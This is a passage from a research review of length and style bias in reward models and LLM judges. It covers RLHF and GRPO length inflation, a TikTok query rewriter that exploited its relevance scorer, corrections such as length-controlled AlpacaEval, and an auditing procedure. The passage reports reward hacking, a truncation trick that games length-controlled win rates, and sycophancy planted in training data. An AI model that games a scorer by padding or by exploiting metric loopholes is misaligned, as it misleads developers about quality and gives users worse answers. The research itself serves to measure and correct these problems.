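A reward that ignored content did about as well as one trained on thousands of preferences. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judge may itself favour length, which would inflate the results of both kinds of training. But on WebGPT the judge preferred the policy trained for length to the starting model and did not prefer the longest of eight answers, which were longer still, so it can't have been judging by length alone. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the policy trained for length won only 53% of comparisons on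 WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The target length probably helped too. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a run whose reward combined correctness with a bonus that kept growing with length. The policy filled its answers with repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and accuracy collapsed.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to keep PPO from lengthening answers. On WebGPT, raising the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, and leaving very long answers out of the updates each cut the average from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. All three lowered the reward. The simulated judge preferred the rescaled version to ordinary PPO in 49% of comparisons, so ordinary PPO's extra 100 or so tokens per answer had raised the reward with no detectable effect on the judge's preferences. A direct penalty on length failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward stopped improving. On RLCD, the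 penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

### Length that comes from the training loss

Answers can also grow because of the way the training algorithm averages its updates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found this in GRPO, which first calculates each answer's advantage over the other answers to the same question,

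$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

which is positive for answers that scored above the group's average and negative for the others. It then divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens $|o_i|$, so every token has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$.

Suppose two wrong solutions both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short solution and −0.001 in the long one. Training discourages the short solution's tokens ten times as strongly, so wrong solutions tend to become longer. Among correct solutions, the same division favours short ones.

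Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so no reward model could have favoured length. Under GRPO, solutions kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. When the researchers removed GRPO's division by length and by the standard deviation, solutions still grew at first, but the growth slowed, and wrong solutions were much shorter than under GRPO.

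They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the published PPO objective does not contain it. One of the five is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the loss may have contributed to the longer answers they reported in 2023. It can't be the whole explanation, because answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148 when Singhal and colleagues kept the same loss but trained the Stack reward model on pairs balanced by length.

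Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports Liu and colleagues with a comparison in which training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the argument but describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because positive and negative examples roughly balance. It describes the effect as more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that works with whole sequences. It also explains that the division pushes a model towards shorter responses if its answers are mostly right and longer ones if they are mostly wrong.

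*Cliff* (2026) goes further and argues that GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are already longer than the incorrect ones. Its measure of the pressure on length amounts to adding up each response's advantage times its length,

$$\sum_i A_i\,|o_i|.$$

Because the advantages add up to zero, the sum is positive only if responses with higher rewards are longer. This calculation counts every token equally, while Liu and colleagues criticise a loss that divides by length, so the calculation and the criticism may apply to different versions of GRPO. *Cliff* notes that with a right-or-wrong reward, a policy cannot earn more by writing longer responses unless they are more often correct. With a learned scorer, the sum is positive whenever the scorer gives longer responses higher scores, whether or not they are better.

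Two other comparisons suggest that both the reward and the algorithm affect response length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) used GRPO with different rewards. Responses shrank to almost nothing when the reward depended only on the outcome, and grew without limit when it also included rubric grades with no length penalty. *GIFT* (2025) compared two training objectives for learned rewards, GRPO and a new one. At 7 billion parameters, answers averaged 2,203 tokens with GRPO and 4,291 with the new objective, even though the new method divides the reward by the square root of response length to counter length bias.

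Either cause could help explain why AI-written code is often longer than necessary. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code quality, lists both as plausible but notes that the studies supporting them did not examine code quality directly.

### Runs with current reward models and judges

Training against a newer reward model can still double the length of a language model's answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models against a reward model from the Skywork-V2 series, then tested them on two sets of chat prompts, with LLM judges scoring the answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy discovered the preference for triple spaces in the same series of reward models.

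| Model and test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard but lost 6 on the other test, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed the decline. The improvement did not require the longer answers. When the researchers scaled down the reward for long answers, the larger model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with an average of 1,178 tokens. The version of GRPO that the researchers describe does not divide the loss by response length, so such division is unlikely to explain the doubling.

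Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, had a similar problem when building a Russian-language model for internal applications at T-Tech. They first tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the average answer on a Russian benchmark grew from 1,388 tokens to 2,064. They then switched to GRPO with a reward model, and the language model learned to add its own questions to its answers and reply to them. Adding a length penalty and making the KL penalty ten times as strong stopped this. Without the stronger KL penalty, benchmark results stagnated while the reward kept rising.

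Their later experiments also help to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the loss. With the length penalty in place, they compared a general reward model with one also trained on the company's own preference data. On the company's test prompts, answers averaged 286 tokens with the general model and 362 with the other, and the second set scored slightly lower. The training procedure was the same, so the difference must come from the reward models. On the public Russian benchmark, however, both led to the same average length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) made a similar comparison, and the reward model that led to shorter answers also led to better ones, according to four LLM judges.

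Training against LLM judges, like training against reward models, can lengthen answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on professional tasks using a range of LLM judges. With every judge, average answer length grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 in law and 2,400 in finance. The paper does not separate useful elaboration from padding. Something other than the judges might also have caused the growth, since the runs had no effective KL penalty and shared the rest of their set-up. In another run, however, answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

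NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes rapid growth in length during training with a generative reward model. Most of this growth was in the model's reasoning, but the reward model judged only the final answer, so the model could hardly have exploited it through longer reasoning. The report therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking. More reasoning may have led to better answers, or the loss may have favoured longer text. Measurements of length bias in a reasoning model should count the reasoning and the final answer separately.

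### A search engine whose queries grew longer

The most detailed account of how a policy exploited a learned scorer comes from a product already in use. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at TikTok that rewrites search queries, using the video a person has just watched as a clue to what they want. The rewriting model's reward came from the relevance model that ranks videos on the site. A rewrite received a higher reward if the relevance model gave high scores to videos people had clicked on and low scores to videos they had ignored.

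During a pilot, the rewrites became longer every week while every measure derived from the reward improved. The researchers identified two causes. First, the relevance model slightly favoured videos that shared words with the query, so the policy learned to add clauses naming several things the person might want. This raised the scores of clicked videos more than those of ignored ones. Second, the system cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens before scoring it, so any text past the limit did not lower the score.

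Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data, one with a mild penalty for length and for reaching the limit. The penalty reduced the share of rewrites that reached the limit from 82% to 38%, and the average length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9. The relevance scores of clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394. Without the penalty, training had kept making queries longer because this was an easy way to raise the relevance model's scores, even though shorter queries could score higher.

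### Formatting and reading level

These runs mainly measured length, but other features may change more. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, reward models favoured structure far more strongly than length. If a model's drafts vary as much in structure as in length, training against such a reward model should increase the use of lists and headings faster than it increases length. People also preferred the structured versions, so some of that change would be an improvement, at least until the formatting became excessive.

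There is even less evidence on reading level. Wang and colleagues trained policies to simplify scientific abstracts, and the grade level of the output did change, but they built the reward from the parts of a readability formula. The closest evidence on a learned scorer comes from *Aligning Autoresearch*, where sentence length drifted away from that of human writing when the only reward came from an LLM.

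The best-of-N formula suggests how large such an effect could be. Suppose a model's drafts have a standard deviation of 1.5 grades on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, and grade level has a correlation of only 0.2 with the reward. Choosing the best of 16 drafts would then raise the average by

$$0.2 \times 1.77 \times 1.5 \approx 0.5$$

grades. A negative correlation of the same size would lower it by as much.

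Reading level can rise or fall as a policy's outputs get longer. Adding hedging clauses to sentences, as TikTok's query rewriter did, raises FKGL if average word length stays the same, while adding short sentences of simple words lowers it. A training log would show the same increase in tokens in either case.

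## Tests of methods for removing length and style effects

A developer who finds that a scorer favours long answers can correct its scores afterwards or change the scorer. Correcting scores takes few resources and works even on a commercial judge whose weights are secret. To change the scorer, the developer can balance its training pairs by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, add a penalty to its training, or edit its internal computations.

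### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

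They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly verdicts depend on length. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi$ allows difficulty to affect some models more than others. The tanh function rises steeply at first and levels off at 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all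 instructions.

Suppose two models are equally good, so that their $\theta$ and $\psi$ terms cancel, and $\phi$ is 0.8. If one model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$, and the longer answer has a 65% chance of winning. The correction sets the length term to zero, which brings the chance to 50%. Without the correction, an answer two standard deviations longer would have a 68% chance, and extra length could never raise it above 69%.

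The corrected figure can still be read as a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 60% of the time, the other wins 40% of the time. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, using all the models together, and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

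To test the correction, they asked the same models to answer normally, as concisely as possible, or with as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in per cent for four of the six models.

| Model | Concise | Concise, controlled | Standard | Standard, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
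| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without the correction, adding one sentence to the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction reduced that range from 41 points to 10, but it reduced Claude 2.1's range only from 15 to 12. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since a detailed answer can contain useful things that a concise one leaves out. The experiment can't distinguish legitimate variation from bias that the regression failed to remove.

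Dubois and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They call the arena a "silver standard" because its voters may also react to surface features. On Compar:IA, by contrast, adjusting human votes for style made them agree less with tests of capability.

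A developer who knows the formula could try to exploit it by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lose, the intact ones win, and the regression attributes the losses to length. It therefore predicts a high win rate if every answer were as long as the baseline's. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. To counter this, they added a small penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes losses to the model's general weakness where possible. The penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still about three times the rate without length control.

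One alternative to the regression computes a model's win rate separately for the instructions where its answer was longer and those where it was shorter, then averages the two. The truncation trick raised scores by 41 points under this correction. Another alternative divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised its scores by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but it agreed slightly less with the arena, and its results no longer behave like win rates.

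### Correcting individual rewards

Length-controlled AlpacaEval requires many answers from each model to a shared set of instructions. The method that Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* needs only a batch of responses with their lengths and rewards. They treat each reward as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends on length alone:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\mathrm{len}(y)).$$

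One method estimates the bonus a reward model gives for length by drawing a smooth curve through the rewards of responses of similar length, then subtracts the curve's value from each reward. Suppose 200-word responses average 1.0 and 400-word responses average 1.8. After the subtraction, a 400-word response with a reward of 2.0 scores 0.2 and a 200-word response with a reward of 1.5 scores 0.5, so the shorter response now ranks higher. The method assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average.

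Across 33 reward models, this correction raised scores on the first version of RewardBench by 2.93 points on average, and the worst loss was about one point. A fixed penalty per character raised scores by 2.18 points, and combining the two raised them by 3.11. These gains are partly due to the benchmark itself. The shorter response is the correct choice in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and in 90% of pairs in its hardest chat section, so almost any change that lowers the rewards of long responses will raise scores. Deliberately over-correcting, by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus, raised them by 3.14 points.

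Huang and colleagues then used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. After the correction, six of the eight rankings agreed better with the most recent Chatbot Arena ranking, and two agreed less well. The fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character was less reliable. It lowered one reward model's correlation with the arena from 0.91 to 0.64 and had no effect on another because that model's rewards ran into the hundreds.

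Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 1,967 characters before DPO training. Training on pairs chosen by one reward model lengthened them to 2,404, while training with rewards corrected by the curve shortened them to 1,867 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%. The fixed penalty did almost as well, with a win rate of 50.0%. Average scores on eight other benchmarks fell in every run, from 62.7 to 60.5 with the original rewards and to 61.9 with the corrected ones.

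### Retraining the reward model

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A penalty proportional to length would fit this curve badly. If it were steep enough to correct short responses, it would overcorrect long ones, because their extra length added little to their reward.

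They then resumed training the reward model with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \big|\mathrm{corr}(r, \hat r)\big|,$$

where $\hat r$ is the small network's prediction. The extra term penalises any correlation between the reward and what length alone would predict. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

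On test pairs where people had preferred the longer response, the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.7% to 73.6%. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter one, it rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. Overall accuracy barely changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the fall is not a real loss, because a program that only counted words would get every pair in the first group right. But the original model may have judged some of the newly missed pairs correctly on their content.

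Their DPO results are more persuasive. When the retrained reward model chose the preference pairs, the average answer length fell from 254 tokens to 174, yet the ordinary win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. GPT-4 was the judge, and its preference for longer answers should have lowered the win rate.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a different term, based on the idea of causal invariance, under which irrelevant features don't affect the reward. They sort the responses into groups by length and penalise differences between the groups' rewards:

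$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in group $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions, so it can detect a difference in spread even when the averages are equal. One version of the method applies the penalty to all responses together, and a conditional version applies it to chosen and rejected responses separately.

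Equal rewards across length groups are not the same as causal invariance. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and better, a reward model that ignored padding completely would still give long answers higher rewards on average, and this loss would penalise it. The conditional version is less strict because it allows chosen responses to be longer and score higher than rejected ones.

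Wang and colleagues' graphs show both versions winning more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also tested a feature other than length by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the chosen responses in a small dataset. After training against an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts, compared with 20% of prompts with the conditional penalty.

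But in an experiment that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58% on reviews that mentioned the unwanted concept, such as music. The other version raised accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias. On restaurant reviews, both versions improved accuracy, so the penalty's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the data.

Developers can also retrain a reward model on edited pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed for the biases they had measured. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *BIASREDUCER* as a comparison for their own method. They mixed edited pairs into ordinary preference data and continued training five reward models on the mixture. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points on three tests of bias, but one model got worse on two of them. These figures may understate the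 benefit of edited pairs, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own.

### Editing a trained reward model

Retraining is unnecessary if the preference for length lies along a single direction in the reward model's activations. *One Bias After Another* tests this using the correct answers to school mathematics problems, concise and wordy, with which its researchers had measured length bias. They averaged the reward model's final-layer activations over the wordy answers, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to unit length. They then removed this direction, $p$, from the activations $h$ of every response before the model computed its reward:

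$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The method reduced the gap between wordy and concise answers both in an older reward model that overrated wordy answers and in newer ones that underrated them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call that no significant loss, but their criterion allowed a drop of up to five points.

The direction came from mathematics, but it also affected rewards for other kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for one newer model, Skywork-Llama-8B. This newer model had penalised wordy mathematics but generally gave longer responses higher rewards. Correcting the penalty therefore slightly strengthened the overall correlation with length, which may also be a fault.

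The researchers also tested the method in best-of-N selection, with 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts, using a new direction estimated from similar prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five reward models. The method did better than Huang and colleagues' curve on both measures, probably because the curve pools all prompts. If prompts asking for essays receive long answers with high rewards, the curve will reflect differences between prompts, which are irrelevant when every candidate answers the same one.

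BiasReducer edits the last layer of the reward model instead of the activations. In most reward models this layer computes a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$ plus a constant, and BiasReducer replaces the weights with

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C,$$

where $C$ is the direction for one feature and $\lambda$ the strength of the edit. When $\lambda = 1$ and $C$ is the same direction as $p$, the result is identical to removing $p$ from the activations, because $w \cdot h' = w' \cdot h$. What separates the methods is how they find the direction and decide how far to go.

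Liu and colleagues train an encoder to represent features such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, using natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites. For each feature, they choose the edit strength that changes rewards the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. Given a new dataset, the program estimates which features influence the rewards there and applies the matching edits, without needing to know which responses people preferred. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the five reward models. RRM, another retraining method, augments the data to balance it.

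| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Retrained on edited pairs | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| Retrained with RRM | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, where accuracy rose from well below chance to about chance. Liu and colleagues built this test from human votes in which style and preference conflict, so a reward model that simply scored styled answers lower could also do well on it. Their training runs, in which they trained two small language models against one of the reward models, are better evidence. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original rewards, but only to 285 with the edited ones. An LLM judge also gave the answers a higher average quality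 rating with the edited rewards (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). For Llama 3.2 3B, the edit shortened answers from 318 words to 291 with no change in rated quality.

### Training a judge to ignore surface differences

An LLM judge writes out its reasoning, so developers can also train the reasoning. The judge in *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then writes marking criteria based on the material differences, grades both answers on each criterion, and picks a winner.

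In the training examples, a larger model wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria for a verdict it already favoured. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{align}}$ is the share of reference reasons that the judge's reasons match. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one reference reason, so a vague reason can't count more than once.

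Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the judge on correct verdicts alone. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but so did the share of verdicts that were correct without matching the reference reasons written by a language model, from 11.5% to 21.6%. On RM-Bench, which includes more misleading differences in style, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The full method reached 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, and cut the share of correct verdicts without matching reasons to 5.1%.

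The evidence that RightDiff resists length bias in training is weaker. When Chen and colleagues used it to choose DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose 13.6 points, from 33.5% to 47.1%. The length-controlled rate rose only 6.3 points, from 36.2% to 42.5%, which suggests much of the raw gain came from longer answers. With an ordinary Skywork reward model, the gains were 11.3 and 5.3 points, so length control reduced the gain by a similar proportion.

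RightDiff's definition of "immaterial" is also disputable. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of an answer, participants chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. A judge that treats lists and headings as immaterial may therefore make different choices from many of the readers it is meant to represent.

### When length carries information

The main objection to all these methods is that they may remove evidence of quality along with the bias. Suppose that quality $Q$ and length $L$, both in standard units and normally distributed, have a correlation of $\rho$, and that a reward model computes $Q + bL$. The average reward at length $L$ is then $(\rho + b)L$, and subtracting it, as post-hoc calibration does, leaves

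$$Q - \rho L.$$

The bonus $b$ is gone, but a penalty of $\rho$ for each standard deviation of length has replaced it. With $\rho = 0.3$, padding an answer by one standard deviation lowers its score by 0.3 points, even if the original reward model had no length bonus.

Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the size of the original length bonus, $b$. With $\rho = 0.3$, the corrected reward has a correlation of 0.95 with quality. The uncorrected reward correlates more strongly with quality when $b$ is 0.2 (0.98) and less strongly when $b$ is 0.5 (0.92), and the two are equal when $b$ is about 0.37. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that their correction helped most where the preference for length was strongest. An ideal correction would subtract only $bL$, but we can estimate only the sum $\rho + b$ from rewards and lengths alone. Separating the two requires edited pairs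 or some other outside evidence.

The sign of $\rho$ differs between datasets. The shorter response is better in 60% of RewardBench pairs, while the longer one is better in 58% of Zhao and colleagues' test pairs. A scorer with no correlation between reward and length would therefore score long responses slightly too high on RewardBench and slightly too low on Zhao and colleagues' pairs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. Huang and colleagues likewise let users subtract only part of the estimated bonus.

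Several of these trials measure success by length-controlled win rates, which remove the whole effect of length on the judge's verdicts, including any part that reflects useful content. A method that over-corrects for length will therefore look better on this measure than it would to readers who wanted the detail.

Some reward models have over-corrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, the newer models that penalised wordy answers sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

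The mathematics experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* shows how hard it is to choose the strength of a correction. As the researchers strengthened the correction for the critic's preference for short solutions, the change in response length went from −35% to +34%. The setting that changed length least had the highest final accuracy. The strongest correction had the highest peak accuracy but the lowest final accuracy, so whether it looked like the best or worst setting depended on when training stopped.

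### Shifting to other features

Removing one feature can increase the influence of another. Suppose the preferences in a dataset depend equally on length and formatting, with a weight of 0.5 on each, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.6. If a reward model can no longer use length, formatting becomes a partial substitute for it, and the best weight on formatting rises to

$$0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

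Removing the length bonus from a finished reward model can make formatting matter more, even if the model's weight on formatting stays the same. In the best-of-N model of the previous section, suppose that length and formatting are independent of each other and of quality, and that each earns a bonus of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will have, on average, 0.72 standard deviations more formatting than the typical draft. If an edit removes the length bonus and changes nothing else, this rises to 0.79, because formatting then accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores.

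*One Bias After Another* warns that correcting a single direction may redirect a bias instead of removing it, because shallow features are correlated with quality and with one another. The trials offer little direct evidence on how often this happens. Huang and colleagues gained 2.58 points on RewardBench by correcting length and Markdown formatting together, less than the 2.93 they gained by correcting length alone. They suggest that the overlap between the two features may explain the smaller gain. Liu and colleagues used several edits at once in their training runs, and unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy both fell, so at least those two did not replace each other.

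This kind of edit may not be able to separate some biases from good judgment. *One Bias After Another* reports that attempts to remove the tendency to agree with users could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

None of these trials was meant to correct for sentence complexity or reading level. BiasReducer's edits cover length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji, and Huang and colleagues' corrections cover length and Markdown. The closest precedent is the style adjustment of the French votes. It included sentence length and readability formulas, but it corrected people's choices rather than an automated scorer's. Reber and colleagues found that one reward model designed to remove length bias may have come to penalise complexity, which suggests that reading level can also change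 as a side effect.

The same methods could in principle handle reading level. Huang and colleagues' curve works with any feature that a program can count, and Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can take extra terms. But reading level depends on the subject. Answers about tax law have a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade than answers about pancakes, so a curve fitted to all prompts together would mix the effects of reading level and topic. The right level also depends on the reader. A correction that made a scorer rate grade 6 and grade 14 versions of the same content equally would be a mistake for medical advice to the public, where the simpler version is usually better.

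## How to audit a scorer for surface proxies

Before choosing a correction, a developer needs to know what the scorer rewards and whether readers want it. The seven steps below combine the methods from earlier sections into one audit, which starts with simple tests and saves the more demanding ones for features that look suspicious.

### Construct validity as the standard

In educational and psychological testing, the main standard for a test is construct validity, which means that it measures the quality it is meant to measure (the construct) and not just something correlated with it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that modern theory treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores, not of the test itself. A judge that rewards elaborate sentences could therefore be valid for scoring an advanced English exam but invalid for scoring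 medical leaflets.

They turn this standard into two conditions that an experiment can check. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and changes its verdict when an edit changes the construct. If $J(x)$ is the verdict on text $x$ and $Tx$ is the edited text, then

$$S = \Pr[J(Tx) = J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that preserve the construct},$$

$$R = \Pr[J(Tx) \neq J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that change it}.$$

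Tests for length or formatting bias measure only $S$. A judge that gives every text 7 out of 10 has a perfect $S$ of 1, but its $R$ is 0.

Chen and colleagues asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Three people had checked which edits made a claim go further. With each judge's threshold set so that $S$ was at least 0.90, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ only 0.319. The judges caught 45% of edits that strengthened a quantifier but only 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". All seven were small or low-cost models, so larger ones may do better. An audit should still include edits that change the construct, because without them a correction that made a scorer less sensitive to everything would look like a success.

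### Step 1: State the quality, the readers and the use

Replacing "a clear answer" with "an adult with no medical training can read the answer once and say what dose to take" turns a vague criterion into one that can be tested on people. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) provides 45 questions for documenting an LLM judge, including what its criteria miss, whose values they reflect, and whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all. The answers depend on what the judge is used for, since a mistake in a medical summary can do far more harm than one in a summary of book reviews.

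The developer should also decide what would count as a failure before seeing any results. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) advises that no single threshold suits every test, because the right one depends on the construct, how the scores are used and the harm errors could cause. Besides agreement with human scores, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) ask for evidence of how automated scoring fits its purpose, relates to independent measures, performs across tasks and affects different groups.

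*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical guide from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests defining a range of effects too small to matter. A common choice is −0.18 to 0.18 in log-odds, which corresponds to picking one version in 45.5% to 54.5% of pairs. This range may be too wide for a scorer that will select among many drafts or train a policy, because selection and training can both turn a small preference into a large change.

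### Step 2: Predict the choices from surface statistics

This step needs ordinary pairs of responses that both the scorer and people have judged. The auditor fits a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to predict the scorer's choices from only the differences in surface statistics, and a second model to predict the human choices from the same differences. Both models should be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit them. If the judgments are scores instead of choices, the auditor can compare the share of variance each model explains.

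The results also help interpret a scorer's agreement with a benchmark. Using surface features alone, Chen and colleagues matched between 54.7% and 67.4% of the labels in four public sets of preference pairs, depending on the set. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge that agreed with 67% of those votes would have done no better than a predictor that used only surface features.

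Human choices are noisier than a scorer's, which makes them harder to predict from anything. If two independent human labels for the same pair agree at a rate $A$, and the surface model matches one label at a rate $a$, its accuracy on noise-free labels would be about

$$a' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2A-1}}.$$

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong and that the errors have nothing to do with the surface features.

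The developer can fit one regression to both the scorer's choices and the human choices to see which features differ in importance between them. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data, with a separate length coefficient for each grader. If the scorer's coefficient is much larger than the human one, the scorer may be using length as a proxy. The gap doesn't prove this, since the scorer may be better than people at recognising some quality that correlates with length.

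### Step 3: Build edited pairs and ask people about them

Edited pairs can test each suspect directly, provided that the edit keeps the meaning. For sentence length, consider these two versions of a piece of advice:

- "Take this tablet with food, the reason being that it can upset your stomach."
- "Take this tablet with food. The reason is that it can upset your stomach."

Both have 14 words and give the same reason, but we calculate Flesch-Kincaid grade levels of 5.9 and 2.3. This split keeps the logical connection, unlike the one in the tree-and-bark sentence. Testing word difficulty requires separate pairs that substitute words, such as "discontinue" for "stop", without changing the sentence structure.

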